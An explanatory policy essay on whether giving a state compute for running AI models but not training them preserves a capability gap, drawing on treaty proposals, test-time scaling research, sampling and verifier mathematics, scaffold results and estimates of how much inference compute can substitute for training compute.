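# Whether sharing compute for inference but not training preserves a gap in AI capability

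## What is inference-only compute sharing, and which gap is it meant to keep?

Inference-only compute sharing is a possible term of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). One state or coalition, the supplier, gives another state, the recipient, a large amount of computing power for running AI models but withholds the computing power needed to build new ones. The hope is that the recipient gets much of AI's economic benefit while the supplier's side keeps control over whether anyone builds more capable and more dangerous AI. Whether that works depends on how different running a model is from building one.

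A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. This produces a base model. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever led to good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone sends it a request, and the chips use the weights, without changing them, to generate an answer in short pieces of text called tokens.

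Training and inference run on much the same chips, and both are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. One Nvidia H100, the chip that policy papers use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 of them a second. Training compute is a large cost that the developer pays once. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference compute is a running cost, paid again for each task. Until about 2024, writers on AI policy could treat that running cost as a detail, because a model's abilities were more or less fixed when training ended. Developers then learned to get much better answers from an unchanged model by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. This is called test-time scaling, and it is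 why an offer to share only inference compute needs closer examination.

### Use in exchange for restraint

The idea of sharing a technology in exchange for restraint in its most dangerous use long predates modern AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology and the other members promise not to pursue the bomb. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that some 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, and they count civilian assistance among several reasons. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the analogy between AI training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive". In that analogy, running a trained model would correspond to generating nuclear power.

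Stafford and Trager ask when such a trade can hold without anyone to enforce it. They model two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both sides. The first state to reach some unknown level of knowledge gets transformative AI, which benefits that state and badly harms the other. In the cooperative outcome, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap in their knowledge stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

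Where ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a large enough lead prevents a race because the laggard loses hope of winning and gives up. Where they bring so much benefit that the laggard would keep racing however far behind it fell, and the prize for coming first is also high, the sharing deal can hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too small, the laggard thinks it has a good chance of winning, and if it is too large, the leader has nothing to fear and stops sharing. In one case that Stafford and Trager compute, both sides cooperate when the gap is exactly two discoveries, but the laggard defects when it is one and the leader defects when it is three or more.

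In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares knowledge, which leaves the laggard able to resume the race and so gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. They find that ongoing payments work less well, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead no longer needs to pay. Inference compute seems closer to the payments than to the knowledge, since the supplier can switch it off and the recipient cannot use it for training. The bargain also depends on the size of the gap. If cheap inference narrows it, the recipient may decide that racing is worth the risk after all.

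### Which proposals contain it

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three linked commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. The shared benefits compensate states for the burden of the other two commitments. The benefits a recipient might choose include "dedicated inference capacity", which is what inference-only sharing would provide, as well as subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, capacity-building and cash. O'Keefe does not ask recipients to stop training, which they could do under common safety standards. O'Keefe is also cautious about the nuclear parallel, because AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

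Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing into three kinds: sharing the resources that go into AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money. They count compute among the resources and value it because a recipient could use it to train new models, adapt existing ones or run applications. They do not propose sharing compute for inference only, but two of their observations are relevant to such an offer. A supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud compute as it sees fit, and it can make benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules.

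Belfield, by contrast, would offer compute for both training and inference. The inducement for a state to join is access to the chips that members need "for frontier training runs and large-scale inference".

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other states in return for cooperation, states the inference-only idea most plainly. Its long list of things American actors could realistically share includes monitored computing power that can be used to run existing models but not for training. The essay gives no terms or numbers for this proposal.

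For terms and numbers one has to go to a draft treaty of November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They regulate training by its size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, they prohibit training.
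- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and trains under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- For a model that predates the agreement, further training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

The prohibition line is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Many of those are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can withdraw them, and apply the 10^23 limit to large modifications of them.

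The rules on chips follow from the rules on training. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility under continuous verification. An owner who stayed just under that limit and trained in secret would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Running existing models remains legal inside the declared facilities. Inspectors may cap the speed of the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference does. To encourage states to join, Scher and colleagues suggest offering "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". In a follow-up post, MIRI describes this as access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, while states that stay outside get no supervised chips.

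This is very close to inference-only sharing, although the draft doesn't use the term and small-scale training stays legal. The larger difference is that the ban also applies to suppliers, so the United States and China would stop training above 10^24 FLOP along with everyone else. The draft therefore preserves a gap between today's models and a superintelligence that no party may build. A gap between supplier and recipient survives only to the extent that the supplier trained stronger models before the agreement and keeps their weights to itself.

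Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design, which is that governments must control inference as well as training if someone has already trained a system that could do catastrophic harm through inference. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They also cite inference scaling as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on very large training runs. Their restrictions on research would cover better algorithms for inference too, so a recipient could run old models as much as its compute allotment permitted but could not lawfully study how to get much more out of them.

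### Five things "gap" can mean

A capability gap is the difference between what the supplier's and the recipient's best systems can do. People measure that difference in at least five ways, and an arrangement can preserve the gap by one measure but not by another.

1. The performance gap is the difference between the two sides' best results on a given task, whatever each side spends to get them.
2. The lag is the number of months between the day the supplier first reaches a level of performance and the day the recipient reaches it.
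3. The task-length gap is the difference between the longest tasks that the two sides' systems can complete, in hours of a skilled person's time.
4. The cost gap is how much more the recipient pays per task at equal performance. One can also express it as the number of copies each side can run on the same chips.
5. The threshold gap is whether one particular dangerous capability, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, lies within the supplier's reach and outside the recipient's.

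Take a simple invented case. The supplier's model solves a certain kind of problem at the first attempt. The recipient has an older model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each independent of the others, and a program that recognises a right answer. An attempt costs the same on either side. The recipient simply keeps trying. It needs a hundred attempts on average, and with about 460 it will have found an answer 99 times out of 100. The performance gap has all but gone. The cost gap is still a hundredfold: with computing power for a million attempts the supplier solves a million problems and the recipient about ten thousand. If the problems are a country's tax returns, that is a serious handicap. If the problem is one that a weapons programme needs to solve once, it hardly matters, and the threshold gap has closed as well. (Had the older model succeeded never instead of rarely, no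 number of attempts would have helped.)

The proposals do not all try to keep the same gap. O'Keefe wants to stop the spread of "harmful or high-risk capabilities", so the gap is defined by a capability threshold. Scher and colleagues in effect do the same, with superintelligence as the threshold. *Sharing the AI Windfall* focuses on relative strength. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it, but concedes that the boundary is blurry. Sharing inference compute falls on that boundary, because it counts as benefit-sharing if the performance gap and the lag persist and as power-sharing otherwise.

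### If nobody cheats

A recipient could break its word, and O'Keefe worries about a state that defects and keeps the shared chips and weights. Hardware offers limited protection for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that owners could probably use today's inference-specialised chips for training without much effort, so future inference-only chips would need a design that prevents it. But the first question is whether the arrangement preserves the gap when everyone complies, because if it doesn't, better inspection will not fix it. The analysis here therefore assumes that the recipient trains nothing above the agreement's limit and has no hidden cluster.

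The case that it closes owes most to Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from the way governments have used training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, drew its line at 10^26. Such lines work if the dangerous models are the ones with the most training behind them. Once a developer can buy performance at run time, a model below the line may do what only models above it used to do. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and so performs like one trained with 10^27. (How good the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute really is remains a matter for measurement.)

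Ord was writing mainly about domestic rules, but the difficulty is worse in a sharing agreement because the supplier itself provides the extra inference. The smaller model in the example is exactly at the MIRI draft treaty's prohibition threshold. By Ord's figures, a recipient could therefore take the largest model the treaty allows anyone to train and, without breaking any rule, use extra inference to match a model a thousand times over the limit. Ord expects the first trouble to come from someone who multiplies inference by perhaps 100,000 for only a small number of important tasks.

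Ord softened the claim between the February and October versions of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). In February, he wrote that rapid scaling of inference at deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models. In October, he wrote that it would "somewhat" lower their importance and "potentially undermine" governance by training thresholds. He also acknowledged that current techniques often reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't help, and that getting past one takes substantial research and engineering.

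All of this concerns what Ord calls inference at deployment, the extra computing power used to serve a user's request. Ord distinguishes it from inference during training, where a developer uses extra computing power to make a model perform above its normal level and then trains a new model on the results. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It began with a network that knew nothing about the game. A search procedure used that network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network could find unaided. The network was then trained to pick those better moves immediately, and the cycle repeated with the stronger network. After 40 days the program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055, which is professional strength. Training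 had put into the network's weights part of what the search had needed extra time and computing power to find, so the network could now use it without either.

Ord thinks it is far from clear that this cycle will work as well for language models. Where it does work, a training ban that is obeyed makes the two sides unequal, because teaching the network is training, and the recipient can do it only within the small limits the agreement allows. It has to use extra inference compute on every task to get the better performance, while a supplier that is free to train can use that compute once and keep the gain.

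Those who think the gap will last argue that better base models still come from training. In the strongest version of this argument, inference scaling works, but the supplier can use it too and starts from a better model, so equal spending at run time leaves the supplier ahead. Scher and colleagues support this view by attributing recent advances in AI primarily to growth in training compute. Ord concedes the central point, writing that heavily trained models also benefit from inference scaling and that the most capable systems will probably still be those that rely on large amounts of compute. Ord adds that extra inference helps most where a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and coding, or where the task would take a person a long time, so a recipient has less to gain from it on other work.

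Both positions can be right, because they are largely about different gaps. Ord's argument concerns the level of capability that a system below the training limit can reach, while the argument from base models concerns how far that system lags behind a supplier that keeps improving. A recipient that always trails by a year still gains each of the supplier's capabilities a year later. That lag may be enough for a supplier that wants to stay ahead of a rival. If the worry is a capability that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the lag only delays the recipient from getting it.

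## How does more computing at run time improve what a model can do?

A trained model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it generates. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates this at about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, plus a term that grows with the length of the text so far. A user who wants to use more compute on a task must therefore have the model generate more tokens. The extra tokens can go into one longer chain of reasoning, many separate attempts at the same problem, criticism and revision of a draft, or a long series of actions with tools. All of this takes little compute compared with training. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each, from a model with 70 billion weights, take about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed would do in under two and a half minutes.

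### Longer chains of reasoning

A model that has to answer immediately can use only the computation for the few tokens in its answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, it does more computation and can use the results of earlier steps in later ones. Users originally prompted models to do this with instructions such as "think step by step". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that, on many benchmarks, this improved performance by as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, at roughly ten times the inference cost. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length without the instruction. Whether this training also adds new abilities is disputed.

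Longer reasoning does not reliably make a model more accurate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared run-time methods on eight open-weight models, using AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each model, the comparison covered problems on which it had produced both short and long chains of reasoning. On the easier problems, all eight models were right more often with short chains. On the harder ones, the models differed. DeepSeek-R1 was right 61% of the time with short chains and 48% with long ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right 22% of the time with short chains and 45% with long ones.

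Nobody controlled the length of these reasoning chains. A model that has already made a mistake may well write a longer chain, so the figures don't show that stopping it early would have led to a correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the reinforcement-learning method used to train each one. If they are right, how much a recipient can gain from longer reasoning depends partly on how someone else trained the model.

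### Many attempts at the same problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance p of being right, independently of the others. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one is right grows with the number of attempts. When p is 1%, that chance is about 63% with 100 attempts and about 95% with 300. When p is 0.001%, it is about 0.1% with 100 attempts, and reaching 63% takes 100,000. As a rule of thumb, 1/p attempts give a 63% chance and 3/p give 95%. Averaging this chance over a set of problems gives the coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right.

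Putting a benchmark score into the formula is an easy mistake, because the score is an average over many problems. If a model scores 1% because it has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts raise its score to about 63%. But if it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, 100 attempts leave its score at 1%. Real benchmarks lie in between. Repeated attempts first solve the problems on which the model often succeeds and then, much more slowly, those on which it rarely does.

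Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. In most of their experiments, coverage c after k attempts followed the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. Coverage on this curve keeps rising towards 100%, but with diminishing returns per attempt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problem reports from software projects, with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which are weaker still, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

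Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A Pythia model with only 160 million weights raised its coverage on mathematics word problems from 0.27% to 57%, but a good part of that is probably luck, because it had 10,000 tries at a short numerical answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led the much larger Llama-3-8B to right answers on school-level problems, and found over 90% of them sound, but they did not do the same check on Pythia.

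### Finding the right answer among the attempts

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which of the attempts solved it. What a user gets is

success = coverage × the chance of selecting a right answer when there is one.

Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition-style mathematics problems. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting an answer by majority vote, by a second model's scores, and by a combination of the two. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. With that method, the chance of selecting a right answer when there was one fell from 49% to 42%, which cancelled nearly all of the gain in coverage.

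Voting stops helping because, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and the wrong ones are scattered, voting over many attempts will almost always pick the right one. But more attempts make a wrong result nearly certain if the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and repeats one particular mistake 20% of the time. In these experiments, accuracy had stopped improving by about 100 attempts.

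Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless found that, with plenty of compute, majority voting was the best choice for every kind of model they tried. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B scored 90% with voting among eight chains and 40% with the first chain to finish, though voting used 23 times as many tokens. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the first chain, 87% to 83%, but that is a difference of one problem on a 30-problem exam. Beam search, in which the software keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step and extends only those, did badly. Qwen3-235B scored 33% with it and 83% with voting, on about the same number of tokens. Because the voting used only eight chains, these results show that modest extra compute still helps newer models but leave open where the plateau lies for them.

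A checker that can judge each answer separately avoids the weakness of voting, because it can accept an answer that appears only once. Its own mistakes then set the limit. Let s be the share of right answers that the checker passes and f the share of wrong answers that it also passes. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of being right, and a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts would yield 100 right answers, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. About 17% of the 595 answers that pass are right. That share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so it would be the same for a million. In practice, the software would accept an answer after about 17 attempts on average, and that answer would usually be wrong.

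The table shows how the two conditions work together, for checkers that pass every right answer.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Attempts needed for 95% coverage | Accepted answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | Accepted answers that are right, if 0.1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 299 | 17% | 91% |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 0.02% | 1% |

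Returns to extra attempts are largest where the model succeeds now and then and a strict checker is available. A model that is nearly always right has little left to gain. One that almost never succeeds needs an enormous number of attempts, and also a far stricter checker, since nearly everything the checker sees is wrong. The same checker is therefore worth more to the owner of a better model. (Errors in the other direction do less harm. If a checker rejects half of the right answers, the user needs about twice as many attempts.)

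In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether model-written code that passes a few tests is actually correct. They used short programming exercises, each with a few visible unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the expected output, and a much larger hidden set. They ran the hidden tests on solutions that had passed the visible ones, and those from weaker models failed more often. One solution, which had to pick the positive numbers out of a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the visible tests because they contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, accuracy after unlimited attempts would still have been below what OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved on its first attempt.

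If a wrong answer that passes the check does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free compute. The models solve the easy exercises in the first few attempts. The remaining exercises are hard, and an answer that passes on a hard exercise is more likely to be wrong.

This ceiling comes from the checker, and much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. Better tests raise the ceiling, and inference compute can help write them. If a second check passes 5% of wrong answers and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. In the example above, this raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. Running the same tests twice adds nothing. Having a model judge its own answers is probably closer to repeating the same tests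 than to adding an unrelated check, because the model is likely to overlook the kind of error it made.

Stroebl and colleagues also point out a flaw in experiments that use the same tests to select answers and to score them. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite comes from such an experiment. Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's own tests, but a programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet.

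How much a recipient of shared compute gains from repeated attempts depends heavily on how easily each attempt can be checked. A program that checks formal proofs accepts no false ones, and an attack on a computer system clearly succeeds or fails. In chemistry or biology, the check is often a laboratory experiment, which costs far more per trial than the tokens do.

### Revision and long runs with tools

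Independent attempts waste information because later attempts don't use what earlier ones produced. In critique and revision, the model or another copy of it reads a draft, lists its faults and writes a new version, so the chance of success can change from round to round. If the chance in round i is p_i, given that the earlier rounds failed, coverage after k rounds is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k). Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each round of feedback. Ten rounds then give coverage of about 43%, compared with less than 10% for ten independent attempts at 1% each.

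Whether feedback raises the chance of success depends on its source. An error message or a failed test gives the model information that the draft did not contain. The model's own opinion of its draft may add nothing, and if it makes the revision worse, a fresh attempt would have been better. Brown and colleagues left feedback out of their experiments, though they expected it to improve the answers while using more compute per attempt.

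A long agent run extends this to a whole piece of work. The model proposes an action, such as searching a document or running a program. Software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes the next action. A run may involve hundreds of steps, so small error rates compound. If each step goes right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Making five complete runs and picking a successful one raises this to about 90%, if there is a way to recognise success. Catching and repairing nine out of ten mistakes within a single run has about the same effect, usually with much less compute.

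A weaker model with 95% reliability per step completes the 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If it repaired nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate would rise to 61%, a far bigger improvement than the stronger model gets. This assumes that the weaker model notices as large a share of its mistakes as the stronger model does.

### What scaffolds add

Software called a scaffold, or harness, runs these loops. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The scaffold builds the model's input, processes its output, calls tools, and tracks the state of the task. It has to track the state because the model retains nothing between calls, so any information from earlier calls that the scaffold leaves out of the next input is lost to the model.

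Building a scaffold takes programmers and trial runs but no training compute, because the model's weights don't change. A ban on training therefore doesn't prevent it, unless the agreement also restricts research, as the MIRI draft treaty does. The recipient can run the scaffold on its ordinary allotment of inference compute.

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the benefit of such additions by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on the same benchmark. For example, Toolformer, a small model with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken over 20 times as much compute to train, so they estimated the gain as equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. For most of the techniques they surveyed, the equivalent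 increase was more than 5-fold, and for many it was more than 20-fold. They looked at three kinds of scaffold in the narrow sense but found enough data for an estimate on only one, an agent that tries several approaches and learns from its errors. On a programming benchmark, its gain was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute, but it used about 80 times as much compute for inference.

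They took these figures from other people's experiments. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is also a much narrower improvement than five times the training would bring, since more training tends to improve everything a little. Several of the techniques, including Toolformer's, also need some training, typically less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for further training of an existing model.

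Software engineering results from 2024 also hint that more computing at run time helps. With a single attempt per issue in an open-source scaffold called Moatless Tools, GPT-4o solved 24.0% of SWE-bench Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7%. A system that combined the same two models in a different scaffold, without any new training, held the record of 43%. Some of the difference may come from combining the models.

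The cleanest comparisons are from 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has a standard scaffold that carries forward only the notes a model saves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled with OpenAI's own scaffold, which kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the older parts of long conversations. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

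ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both the standard scaffold and the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that at the highest reasoning setting Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 in the standard scaffold and 98.6% for $17,332 in the adapted one. At the medium setting, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 in the standard scaffold and 98.4% for $19,285 in the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

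Changing the scaffold raised an unchanged model's score by 30 to 60 percentage points. In the September tests it also saved money, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work it out again. Total spending is therefore an unreliable guide to performance on such tasks. In the standard scaffold, for example, Astra did better and cost less at higher reasoning settings, because it finished the games in fewer actions.

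The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, however. A score that tripled cannot have started above 33%, so if both companies scored the same games, GPT-5.6 Sol in a standard scaffold must have been far behind Astra's 62.7%. The new model therefore contributed a good deal. It is also debatable which scaffold's score should count as normal. The standard scaffold discards most of a model's reasoning after each step, and the main change in the adapted one is that it keeps that reasoning. If the adapted score is the normal one, the comparison measures how much poor memory lowers a model's score, and a user whose scaffold already has a decent memory shouldn't expect another 30 points from the next improvement.

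### Does a scaffold carry over to a weaker model?

Scaffold code is easy to move between models. Brown and colleagues ran Moatless Tools with three models from three developers. Moving to a stronger model can be just as easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a customer, the maker of the coding agent Devin, which was putting the new model into its existing scaffold on launch day and reported its best results so far on an internal test. A recipient with an open-weight model could also rebuild the adapted ARC scaffold. OpenAI's service hides a model's reasoning from the user and needs a special setting to preserve it, but anyone who runs the weights on their own machines has the reasoning as plain text.

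A technique's code can be reused with another model, but the gain is less certain to carry over. Davidson and colleagues observed that many techniques begin to work only when a model is large enough, and that writing out intermediate steps usually helps larger models more. With Moatless Tools, the weaker DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues in a single attempt, well below the other two models. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol proportionally more than Astra, raising its score threefold, compared with about 1.6-fold for Astra at its highest setting. But Sol started from a much lower score and still finished behind.

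How much a scaffold helps a weaker model probably depends on how heavily it relies on the model's judgement. Storing text, running tests and restarting a failed job are ordinary programming and work the same with any model. Choosing which notes to keep, splitting a large task into sensible parts and noticing that a plan has failed all depend on the model's judgement, and a scaffold built around a strong model may leave more of these decisions to it. A recipient with a weaker model could replace some of them with fixed rules and extra checks, but would need more engineering and more tokens. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains change with training compute, and the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons cover only recent models from one developer, so neither gives a figure for how much a frontier scaffold would improve a model that is two years older.

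## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

Several researchers have estimated how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. Their estimates are closer than one might expect, given that they come from a board game, competition mathematics and public leaderboards.

### Curves of equal performance

A graph can show the trade-off, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude. The combinations that reach a given level of performance, such as 70% on some test, form a curve. Its middle part slopes down to the right, because a model with more training needs less computation per task. The steepness of that slope is the exchange rate, which is how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. At an exchange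 rate of 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute, and at 2 it needs a hundred times.

Inference compute can replace training compute only over a limited range. At the left, the curve is vertical, because models with so little training plateau below the required performance however much inference compute they use. At the right, the curve is flat, because even the best-trained model needs some compute to produce a short answer. The result looks like an L with a sloping corner. A recipient with a weaker model has to use more inference compute to match the supplier, and can do so only if its model lies to the right of the vertical part.

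Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effect on the economy, puts this shape into a formula. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.) Suppose that a model with training compute T* can do a task at the lowest possible inference cost. A model with less training compute, T, then needs

(T*/T)^m

times that cost, where m is the exchange rate. The multiplier has a cap, K, so the task is out of reach for any model with less training than T*/K^(1/m). If extra inference helps up to a hundredfold and the exchange rate is 1, the weaker model can have 100 times less training and still do the task. If the exchange rate is 2, it can have only 10 times less. The cap matters as much as the rate, and it is much harder to measure.

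### From Hex to language models

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method closely related to AlphaGo Zero, and varied how many positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about 15 times less search at the same playing strength, an exchange rate of 1.18 (15 ≈ 10^1.18). Search could not fall below one position, which is the flat foot of the L, and each network's strength levelled off as its search grew.

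Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them. Cutting training by nine tenths therefore saves a great deal of computation, while searching 15 times as much for one move still takes very little. But the player has to repeat that larger search at every move. Hex is also much simpler than language modeling. Training a network to play perfectly on the 9×9 board took under three hours on one gaming graphics card.

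In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI collected results for several techniques that trade training compute against inference compute, including some for language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of the span of training compute and the span of inference compute over which each technique can make this trade. Dividing one span by the other gives the technique's average exchange rate.

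| Technique | Training compute saved, at most | Inference compute added | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model on less data | 1.2 orders | 0.7 orders | 0.6 |
| Leaving a model unpruned (pruning removes weights to make it cheaper to run) | about 1 order | about 1 order | about 1 |
| Tree search, as in Hex and Go | 1.6 orders | 1.6 orders | 1 |
| Repeated attempts, answers costly to check | 1 order | 1.45 orders | 1.45 |
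| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 orders | 6 orders | 2 |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Two of the five techniques in the table are of little use to someone who receives finished weights, because the developer chooses a model's size and decides whether to prune it while building it. The recipient can only search, sample and let the model reason for longer.

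Other figures fall in the same range. Davidson and colleagues' estimates imply exchange rates of about 1.05 for step-by-step reasoning and 1.9 for an agent that learns from its errors. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* interprets Jones, Villalobos and Atkinson as showing that one order of magnitude of inference compute is often worth between half an order and one order of pre-training compute, which is an exchange rate between 1 and 2.

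The exchange rate also determines how much a recipient loses by being unable to train. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. At an exchange rate of 1, the developer could use 10 units for each and serve its users equally well, cutting the total from 101 to 20. A recipient under inference-only sharing cannot shift compute to training in this way, so it loses more the more it uses AI.

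### Easy problems, hard problems and models built for sampling

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, asked what a developer with a fixed total budget should do: train a model about 14 times larger, or keep the small one and let it work harder on each problem. Their problems came from competition mathematics. If the larger model has M times as many weights and the same training data, the small model can use

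M + 3 × (training tokens / inference tokens) × (M − 1)

times its usual inference compute before the two options cost the same. The 3 is there because a token costs three times as much to train on as to generate. With M = 14, and ten training tokens for every token that users will ever request, the small model may use 404 times its usual compute. If the two numbers are equal it may use 53 times, and if users request ten times as many tokens as the model trained on, only 18 times.

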